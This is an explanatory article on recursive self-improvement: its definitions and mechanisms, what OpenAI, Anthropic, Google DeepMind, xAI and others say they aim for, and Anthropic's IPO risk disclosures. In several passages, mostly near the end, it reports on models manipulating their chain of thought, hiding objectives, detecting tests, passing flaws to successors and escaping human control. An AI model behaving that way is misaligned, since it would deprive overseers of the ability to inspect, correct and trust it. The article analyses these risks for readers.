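# Recursive self-improvement as a goal of AI developers

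## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a repeated process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades was mostly speculation about the far future. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now discuss it publicly. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. People disagree about how far these companies want RSI, whether it can work, and how openly the companies describe where it might lead. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the term for quite different things.

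### From one program to a research organisation

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, made the original argument in a 1965 passage that Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, with human intelligence "left far behind". "Intelligence explosion" now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

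Ord notes that Good left implicit the step in which each better machine designs a still better one. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it does not cover today's systems, which help with some parts of the work and fail at others.

Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky gave the idea a more specific form, a "seed AI" that would be able to learn new things and modify its own architecture, so that each revision left it better at making the next. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls Yudkowsky's 2008 description of this as "rewriting your own source code in RAM", meaning in the computer's working memory while the program runs. This process would not require a laboratory, a training run or a staff.

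Current AI models are poorly suited to improving themselves by direct self-editing. A language model's abilities sit in billions of numerical parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Nobody knows how to make a model more intelligent by editing those numbers by hand. But a model can help a company do the research that leads to a new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes how AI's role in that work has grown at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) write and edit entire files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the essay's final stage, dated only "20XX?", agents build and train models.

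Lermen objects that AI-automated research of this kind is not RSI in the narrow sense, and that the difference changes some of the consequences. A participant in the forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* similarly distinguishes "hard" RSI, in which a model keeps its memories and goals while its architecture changes, from "easy" RSI, in which model A trains model B from scratch. The objection has some force, because a successor trained from scratch is a separate system whose goals may differ from those of the model that trained it. Companies' automated research also moves at the pace of experiments and training runs, which gives people chances to intervene. But developers and most of their critics now use the term in the broader sense.

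### Weak, middle and full

Even within the broader usage, some companies define RSI as any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times.

Under the weak definition, any AI contribution to the next model counts as RSI. Ord's very inclusive version covers cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fade. By that standard, RSI has been happening for some time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written largely at Google DeepMind, gives as examples the automated search for better network designs, the automated tuning of training settings, and the everyday use of AI to write research code.

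A middle definition requires AI to do most of the work while people still direct it. In one of three possible futures Anthropic describes, AI development becomes substantially automated, but humans still set research directions and judge results. OpenAI's "automated research intern" fits this arrangement. According to Fortune (2026), the company defines it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

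Full RSI is the strong form, in which AI systems design, build and train their successors without people directing the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines the threshold more precisely. It divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as which experiments to run or whether to deploy a model. It counts the handover as complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do all of this with no human involved. A company might have a system able to build its successor and still not authorize it to do so.

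Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, summarised in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), uses some of the same words differently. Under it, RSI is weak when a system optimises its performance inside a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, and strong when the system improves its own ability to improve. The distinction does not depend on human involvement, so even a fully automated search over network designs would be weak in Yampolskiy's sense.

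Because RSI has so many definitions, one company can truthfully say both that it is already here and that it is not here yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, opens by stating that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". Three months earlier, the company had written of RSI, "We are not there yet." The September statement is about AI contributing to its own development, while the June one is about full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, on the scale Anthropic uses, an autonomous AI would identify a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Anthropic said it had not reached that level in any of the research work it measured. Musk made both claims in one set of remarks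 about xAI's Grok models, saying that "every successive model is built by the one before it" and that the process was not yet fully automated.

The weak definition is also flawed, because it leaves out the recursion. The newsletter Turing Post points out that a model which writes a useful training script has contributed to AI development, but that it is a stronger claim to say the contribution makes the next round of development more effective. It is stronger still to say this can continue without people directing it. Programmers have always used computers to build better computers. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop of researchers, company staff and policy experts. Some participants saw the early stages of Good's feedback loop in the way AI companies now work. Others saw something closer to the move from machine code to modern programming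 languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Evidence that AI does a growing share of the work cannot settle this dispute by itself, because both sides expect the share to grow.

### How developers build a model, and where AI enters

AI research and development (AI R&D) covers everything that goes into a new model: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training and testing. Training has several stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of mostly human-written text and adjusts its parameters to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further on curated examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards success on tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much compute (hardware and running time) as pretraining, or more. This shift matters for RSI because AI models can produce many of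 the tasks, answers and grades used in the later stages.

The training is part of a larger cycle of research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks this cycle into more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). The tasks fall into six phases, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

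Suppose a team suspects that adding more worked proofs to the training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Someone must decide to give this idea compute before other ideas. The team then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models that differ only in the extra proofs and comparing them on a test. It writes the code, collects the proofs, and runs the training, watching for crashes and keeping the machines working. It analyzes the scores to judge whether the proofs or chance caused any difference. Finally, it reports the result, and someone decides whether to add the proofs to the full-scale model's training data.

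AI can help with every phase, though so far it has been used much more in some than in others. Its most familiar use is in building, which involves more than writing code. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. In analysis, developers use language models at massive scale to grade solutions and filter training data. AI does the least in deciding what to pursue. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

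A smaller project shows the same unevenness. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, nine core contributors used a five-level scale to rate how independently AI had worked on eleven kinds of task. They rated experimentation, monitoring and deployment engineering at level 4. The design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm got level 2, where people specify the procedures AI follows and handle the exceptions. These ratings are a team's opinions of its own work, but they agree with Anthropic's account of where people are still needed.

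The six phases describe how people do research, and AI-run research might not follow them. Epoch AI notes that AI systems that communicate differently might never need to write a memo summarising their findings, and that future progress could come in ways that look nothing like current research. A task list would not cover that kind of progress.

### What improves, and how fast

The obvious way for an AI system to improve its successor is to pass on better code. Genewein and colleagues describe two other mechanisms and take the names of all three from human evolution.

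"Genetic" improvement changes code and designs, such as network architectures, training algorithms and chip layouts. It affects how efficiently a system turns data and compute into ability. AI systems can alter such code and designs quickly and in detail, which humans could never do to their own genes through biological evolution.

"Memetic" improvement works through data, much as people grew more capable by accumulating books and tools. A model uses compute to solve a hard problem, and its answer becomes training material or a reference for later models. The standard example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. It played against itself, used search to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, trained the network on the results, and repeated the process until it surpassed human players. Its design stayed the same throughout. Research seldom provides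 a signal as clear as the result of a game, and naively training a model on its own output again and again can make its performance level off or even degrade.

"Cooperative" improvement comes from many agents dividing up the work. Specialisation frees resources to run more agents, and a larger group can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter. Groups of AI agents today gain mostly by working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions.

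All of this can happen in software, on chips that a company already has. Ord explains that recent economic models concentrate on this case because if researchers make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as much AI labour, which can then search for further efficiency gains. He notes that this is, strictly speaking, an explosion in the amount of labour and not in intelligence, although the extra labour could also go into making the models smarter.

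A hardware loop is slower because, although AI may help design a better chip, a factory still has to make it and someone has to install it. Genewein and colleagues expect such physical steps to dampen the process. They estimate three recent annual trends: better hardware has multiplied the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5, growing investment has multiplied the stock of compute by about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. A software loop works on the algorithms. It still has delays, because even AI researchers running at superhuman speed must wait for experiments to finish, and the experiments keep getting larger. Whether it would accelerate or gradually stop depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

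### What would count as a goal

Calling RSI a developer's goal is a claim about what the developer intends, and the evidence for intention varies in strength. The claim also applies to a particular version of RSI, since a company may aim for the middle form and only predict the full one.

The clearest case is a stated aim, where someone who can speak for the company says it is trying to bring about the outcome. OpenAI, for example, says it intends to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Since this would still involve some human input, the target as described falls short of full RSI.

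A developer's plans and spending can also imply that it is aiming for recursive self-improvement, if they would make little sense otherwise. Reserving a large part of the company's compute for experiments that AI agents choose themselves would be strong evidence of this aim. Buying coding assistants for engineers is not evidence of it, since software companies commonly do this. The strength of the evidence depends on how well other explanations can be ruled out.

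People sometimes forecast things they dread, so a forecast is not necessarily a goal. Musk has predicted that xAI might reach full automation by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. Anthropic has said that current trends point toward AI capable of developing its own successor, and that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Both statements are forecasts in form, but because the forecasters run the companies that would build these systems, the statements are stronger evidence of intention than the same words from an outsider.

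Finally, RSI could arise as a side effect of commercial work. A company might automate one task because a machine is faster, then another because a rival has done so, and end up with a closed loop that nobody set out to build. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate as rapidly as they can, even if they consider the effects undesirable. The pressure grows as automation proceeds, because the steps that people still perform become the bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a human to respond. A manager who wanted only to cut that waiting time would have reason to remove people from the process, whatever the company's position on RSI.

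## What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI has made the most explicit public commitments to RSI, including dates. Other large developers mainly describe it as something they expect or fear, and some have hardly used the term. The fact that a developer doesn't call RSI a goal is weak evidence about what it wants, because several companies that never call it a goal describe doing work that would lead to it.

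### OpenAI's dated targets

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described AI's part in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that this was not the same as a system updating its own code "completely autonomously" (Fortune, 2025). By October Altman planned for OpenAI to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

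On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), the intern's work includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI describes the next system more loosely, as one that can work under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), "enabling iterative improvements". The announcement contains no test for whether a system is an automated AI researcher, so in March 2028 OpenAI will again judge for itself whether it has met its target.

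The company gives several reasons to automate research, but says these do not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It wants the decision about whether to pursue it to depend on whether people can stay in control and on what an informed democratic public chooses. The company says it does not know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI", but ends by calling progress toward aligned RSI important for its mission.

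OpenAI endorses *aligned* RSI but declines to endorse *rapid* RSI. A company could in principle want one without the other, but the speed may be hard to choose separately in practice. A system that finds improvements faster than people do will speed up research unless someone holds it back, and OpenAI does not say what speed would be too fast.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki states the aim more directly. He writes that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI" because the company believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier (Pachocki, 2026). He adds that OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research in particular, but does not prioritize this because of the urgency it feels about RSI and automated alignment research. OpenAI would have less reason to make this choice if it merely expected RSI to happen.

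Pachocki presents the decision as a repeat of one OpenAI made around 2017, when it saw that its systems kept improving with more compute and sought far more than it had planned to use. OpenAI believed then, too, that this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what came of the technology.

In the rest of the essay, Pachocki says he has a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI, and he is concerned that nobody is prepared for the consequences. He also says that greatly accelerating deep learning research, especially in the short term, is not the right thing for the research community to do collectively. OpenAI is therefore aiming for an outcome that its chief scientist doubts the field should hurry toward. The aim and the warning are compatible, since a company can compete while preferring that everyone move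 more slowly, and an accurate summary of the position includes both.

OpenAI also takes the goal for granted on less prominent pages. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, a job advertisement for the company's Recursive Self-Improvement team, gives the team's purpose as building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research", a goal that goes beyond the intern. In *Hello World*, the first post on their blog, OpenAI's alignment researchers describe their subject as the safe development and deployment of increasingly capable AI, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement".

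### Anthropic's forecast, and what the company is doing meanwhile

Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, sets no such target. On its face, it is a forecast and a warning about the trend toward AI that develops its own successor. Anthropic calls that outcome "not inevitable" but thinks it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Abandoning a plan changes what the planner does, while abandoning a forecast does not change the outcome. An economist who stops expecting a recession does not prevent one, but if Anthropic stopped handing research to Claude, its own part of the trend would stop that day. In the essay's opening lines, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe the trend as something the company is doing, writing that "we are delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". They later write that the future depends partly on whether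 the trend continues and partly on "what we choose to do if it does".

The essay says that when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it, Anthropic added an automated Claude reviewer. The company also tests each new Claude model by having it try to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In another project, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments. Favaro and Clark expect Anthropic's staff to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as their own.

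Software firms everywhere hand coding to AI, which reasonably explains the code but explains less well why a company would have agents run a research project from end to end and then publish the result as a step towards AI that builds AI. The essay seems to describe a plan already under way for the middle form of RSI, in which AI does most of the work and people direct it. Favaro and Clark think Anthropic is probably heading into this future, one of three that the essay sketches.

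The essay calls full RSI "closing the loop" and contains neither a promise nor a refusal to get there. In that future, people would mostly oversee and verify a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Misalignment that is rare in today's models might compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Models might also solve alignment problems that people have not, or be wise enough to halt development if they cannot solve them. Favaro and Clark say the outcome of alignment in this future is among the things they are least certain about.

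Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who heads the company's research institute, estimates a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He told the Associated Press, in a report published by the Los Angeles Times, that pursuing recursive self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", and added, "And yes, they're doing it."

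### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's leaders have said less about targets than about where the industry is going. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, told Axios that Google was exploring models that keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Axios treated this as RSI, but the two ideas are related but distinct, since a model can keep learning from its users without helping anyone build the next model.

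In May, Hassabis said of RSI proper that "all the leading labs are quite focused on that" (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He said it could speed up research but also carried risks. He described progress so far as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive. "All the leading labs" presumably includes his own, so the remark implies, rather casually, that DeepMind is aiming for RSI.

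Jasjeet Sekhon, the unit's chief strategy officer, went further at a summit in Berkeley in August. The Information reported his view that RSI is a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on data centers. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, he conceded that AI revenues do not yet sustain that spending, but thought it unwise to bet against it because "the makings of RSI" are already there. He compared RSI to steam engines building the next steam engine. If he is right, companies are spending on the assumption that RSI will work and help them recover the money, whether or not their mission statements mention it.

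Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis that same month. In a Financial Times interview, published in Spanish by Acento as *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent jump in the abilities of Google's models, and their faster release, to advances in RSI. He also said that Google would never entirely give up human oversight, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence. This may be a refusal of full RSI, but it would also be compatible with Anthropic's most automated future, in which people still oversee the work without directing it.

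His use of the term also shows how quickly the vocabulary has changed. In May, Hassabis spoke only of "soft" self-improvement. By late November, his successor was attributing a product cycle to RSI. The models had improved in between, but the later claim is also true only under a looser definition of RSI.

### Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, gives the earliest dates. At the 2026 Abundance Summit, he forecast full automation by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, according to TeamDay's summary, *Elon Musk*. He also said there that a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very fast rise in AI's abilities, had already begun. The Los Angeles Times reported that he told the audience people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving xAI's Grok models.

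Musk phrases this as a prediction, but because he runs the company and gives dates, it is close to an aim. It is unclear how much weight the dates deserve. In June he said that SpaceX would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* noted that by late September three new versions of Grok had come out, but the monthly from-scratch releases had not. That same week Musk predicted that SpaceX would match Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in two to three months, which implies that the developer with the nearest date for full automation was still behind them.

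### Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls the company's goal "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and humanity at large. In a 2025 essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he rejected "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". This distances Microsoft somewhat from full RSI, but Suleyman was describing the finished system, not how Microsoft intends to do its research. A company could in theory use heavily automated research to build a carefully limited product.

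Meta's best-known statement is a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence" by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", though the improvement was slow for now, and gave this as the reason for his confidence that superintelligence was in sight. He did not say that Meta was trying to develop this into a closed loop of self-improvement.

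Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, said at its cloud conference in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to iterate on itself and surpass people. In the last stage of his roadmap, AI would build its own training infrastructure, improve its own data pipelines and upgrade its own architecture. This is close to full recursive self-improvement, and Wu presented it as a goal without giving a date. A single speech is weak evidence of Alibaba's aims and even weaker evidence of the aims of Chinese developers in general.

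### Companies founded for the purpose

Some start-ups raised their money by pitching RSI to investors. Richard Socher, who also runs the search company You.com, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with former researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. In January 2026, Bloomberg put the company's likely valuation at around $4 billion. By August it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

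Socher is stricter about the term than the large developers are. In Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, he complains that people confuse RSI with automated research. He considers using a coding agent to train a smaller model a very weak form of RSI. In his view, a fully self-improving AI would have access to everything that shapes a model: its training data, its tokenizer, every stage of training, and what happens once it is in use. It would then build a new version of itself, working toward objectives set by people. Socher is also much more optimistic than OpenAI's chief scientist, and maintains that there is no path by which AI ends humanity.

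Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left the company with several colleagues in August to start Discovery Loop, which aims to accelerate and eventually automate machine-learning research. Axios reports that Discovery Loop plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures, with computing power from Google and funding led by Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures. The founders of Ricursive Intelligence, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who earlier led Google's work on using AI to design chips, want AI to design better chips, which would then train better AI. By early 2026 they had raised about $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

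The table sorts the main statements. A warning here means a statement that RSI could go badly, whoever brings it about.

| Developer | Date | Wording | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | October 2025 | "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Aim |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | "aligned RSI is important for our mission" | Aim, with conditions |
| OpenAI (Pachocki) | September 2026 | "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI" | Aim, forecast and warning |
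| Anthropic | June 2026 | "not inevitable", but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | Implied aim (middle form); forecast and warning (full RSI) |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | May 2026 | "All the leading labs are quite focused on that" | Implied aim |
| Google DeepMind (Sekhon) | August 2026 | "key part of the investment thesis" | Implied aim |
| xAI (Musk) | March 2026 | Full automation by the end of 2026, "but not later" than 2027 | Forecast close to an aim |
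| Microsoft (Suleyman) | 2025 | "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" | Aim of limited autonomy |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | July 2025 | "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" | Weakly implied aim |
| Alibaba (Wu) | September 2025 | Superintelligence that iterates on itself | Aim, undated |
| Recursive Superintelligence (Socher) | January 2026 | "close that loop" | Aim |

### Who the statements are for

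All of these people were addressing particular audiences. OpenAI's advertisement is meant to attract researchers, who may well prefer an employer that promises to automate science. Sekhon had a very large bill to defend. The financial press reports Musk's forecasts as news about SpaceX's share price. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June essay while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Axios called the company's research agenda on RSI "also a positioning play", since Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible developer. Clark replied that the motive had always been to "tell the whole story".

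Some of the strongest language is openly meant to influence governments. Hassabis told Axios that his phrase about humanity standing in the "foothills of the singularity" was deliberately "a little bit provocative", because he wanted officials and economists to prepare faster. The phrase may still be sincere, but readers can't use it to gauge how near he thinks RSI is.

Investors and recruits reward a company for making RSI sound close, while regulators may reward it for making RSI sound supervised. Even a warning can serve as advertising, because people may assume that a technology its makers fear is powerful. Statements that could hurt the company making them therefore deserve more weight than those that flatter it. For example, OpenAI's admission that it cannot yet reach full RSI safely is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it gives critics a reason to ask why the company is working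 toward it.

A developer's silence about recursive self-improvement (RSI) is even weaker evidence of its aims than a public statement. Amir Efrati, who wrote The Information's report on Sekhon, first heard researchers use the term in early 2023 but thought companies had begun using it publicly only in the weeks before August 2026. Altman's remarks from 2025 show that public use began somewhat earlier. Still, if Efrati's memory of 2023 is right, people inside the industry were treating RSI as a goal for two years or more before any chief executive attached a date to it.

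### The reasons they give

OpenAI's most general reason is that automated research would make advanced AI cheaper, so that people worldwide could benefit. Socher hopes to "automate the scientific method". Anthropic expects a system that can do AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, though Favaro and Clark are cautious about how quickly people would benefit, since greater intelligence would not remove the need to wait decades to see a drug's long-term effects. These are good reasons to want capable AI but weaker reasons to want RSI, because ordinary research would presumably bring many of the same benefits later. RSI would bring them sooner, but Anthropic itself thinks a workable slowdown would probably be good.

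A second reason is competition. Pachocki argues that RSI is the only way to stay at the frontier. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports in English on an interview in which Kavukcuoglu said that being at the frontier is "priority zero". Anthropic worries that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. But every company can make this argument about the others, and the argument gets stronger as more of them act on it.

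Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX must therefore build it before others do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it matters who builds it first if nobody will be able to control it. One possible answer is that the first builder could shape the system's values before it becomes uncontrollable, but Musk did not say this in the reported remarks.

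One reason developers give for automating AI research is that it could help with alignment. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," OpenAI writes. Pachocki argues that developers cannot predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training because they have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and he thinks they are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. There is some early evidence that AI can help with alignment research. Anthropic's agents did much better than two human researchers on one alignment problem, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

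The objection is that the same system also speeds up everything else. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many safety experts fear RSI because nothing guarantees that alignment will advance as quickly as other abilities. OpenAI concedes this and says it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace. Pachocki's essay gives grounds for a stronger version of the objection. He writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. A program's speed is easy to measure, but it is hard to measure whether a model would behave well when it believes nobody is watching. If automated research inherits this bias, it will help capabilities more than alignment, even when a company asks for both.

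Checking the results is also getting harder, so people would have to trust an automated alignment researcher most when they were least able to inspect it. One of OpenAI's main ways of detecting misbehavior is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it down.

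Pachocki replies that safety and capability research have never been easy to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as alignment work and became central to building the first AI assistants. He argues that developers should therefore direct the increasingly automated research process at alignment and make a fresh case for safety as each more capable system arrives. The example also counts against his argument, because this alignment research helped to launch the products now funding the AI race.

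The other part is defence. Other people's AI will attack computer systems and may help to engineer pathogens, and Pachocki thinks that only powerful, aligned AI can protect against it. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds the argument circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI, and notes that Pachocki also wants companies to slow down. But building defences is reasonable if dangerous systems are coming from elsewhere anyway, so the argument is not entirely circular. It justifies only as much speed as the defence needs, though, and a company at the frontier is itself one source of the dangerous systems.

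The strength of the alignment reason depends on how a company divides its automated researchers between safety and other work. None of the developers gives a figure for that split in these statements. OpenAI reports that when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026, increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop in Astra's compute. Pachocki says that scaling should wait for confidence in safety, and that auditors, governments or international bodies should enforce the wait.

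## What developers tell investors

Anthropic sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its Form S-1 registration statement three days before publishing its June essay on AI that builds AI, as the Miami Herald noted. A company must file this form, which includes a prospectus for buyers, before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic released the full text on October 26, 2026, and amended it the following month. In the filing, the company describes much the same research as in the essay, but investors can sue if the filing's description misleads them.

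### Liability for a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to keep the rest from misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. A blog post carries much less legal risk, because anyone suing over it under the general anti-fraud rule must usually prove intent or recklessness.

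Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while including one does little harm when every other prospectus is full of them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings (IPOs) at the University of Florida, said of Anthropic's list that companies going public commonly disclose a great many risks.

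Promises to investors carry more legal risk, especially in an IPO. Since 1995, US law has protected many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded IPOs from that protection. If Anthropic had given investors a date for having an automated researcher and then missed it, they could have claimed that it misled them. The lack of a target in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company has none.

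These incentives produce a lot of protective boilerplate. Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing AI for humanity's benefit. The term appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also warns, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," which does not imply that it expects to fail.

Listing a risk shows that a company thought it worth mentioning, but not how likely the company thinks it is. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The prospectus's statement that AI "could pose" existential risks would be just as accurate if he thought the chance was one in a thousand.

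The facts a company states in a warning are better evidence than the warning itself. If a company warns that a fire could destroy its only factory, the fire is hypothetical, but investors can hold the company to its statement that it has one factory. Courts have also allowed lawsuits claiming that a company misled investors by describing something that had already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed such a lawsuit over a security flaw at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

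### AI building AI in Anthropic's filing

CBS News counted 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing. An earlier draft, which Reuters reviewed, had about 80 pages on risk and 48 on the business, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

*Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it believes AI will "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, "potentially" curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The company adds that Claude has already discovered a molecular machine that might be useful for gene editing. The word "believes" matters legally because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration statement does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

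Anthropic describes RSI as both an opportunity and a danger. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report, translates longer passages of the filing. In one, the company confirms that it uses AI in its research and development, and warns that building more capable AI with AI could bring serious safety risks, especially if this greatly speeds up the work. It adds that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides for monitoring and reducing those risks as the company approaches RSI.

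Anthropic states in its risk factors that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It says this is why misbehaviour inside the company would matter so much, since a misaligned model could undermine the research or introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". The company presents such misbehaviour as a possibility, but it states as fact that models do the research. It therefore faces legal liability for a claim that readers of its essay had to take on trust.

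A second warning is that models could pass their flaws on to later models, which Anthropic says would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. For example, a model with a subtle fault could write practice tasks for its successor and grade the answers. The successor would learn to give answers that the faulty model grades highly, and if the company then used the older model to check the new one, the same fault would affect the check.

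According to Nolan, Anthropic also tells investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. In the draft, Anthropic called it a "significant limitation" that a model might detect when it is being tested.

The last warning is about speed. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes Anthropic's statement that using AI in its own research "may cause the capabilities of our models to advance more rapidly than our ability" to make them safe. The company might produce new models too quickly to evaluate them. These problems make each other worse, since a company with less time per model and less reliable tests is more likely to miss an inherited flaw.

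### The November amendment

On November 2, Anthropic added to the speed warning, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz called this "a highly scary sentence to have a company put in its S-1". According to 凤凰网, Anthropic based the statement on internal measurements and on what it expects of its next models. The company had not found that any existing model crossed the threshold, though it was still assessing the data.

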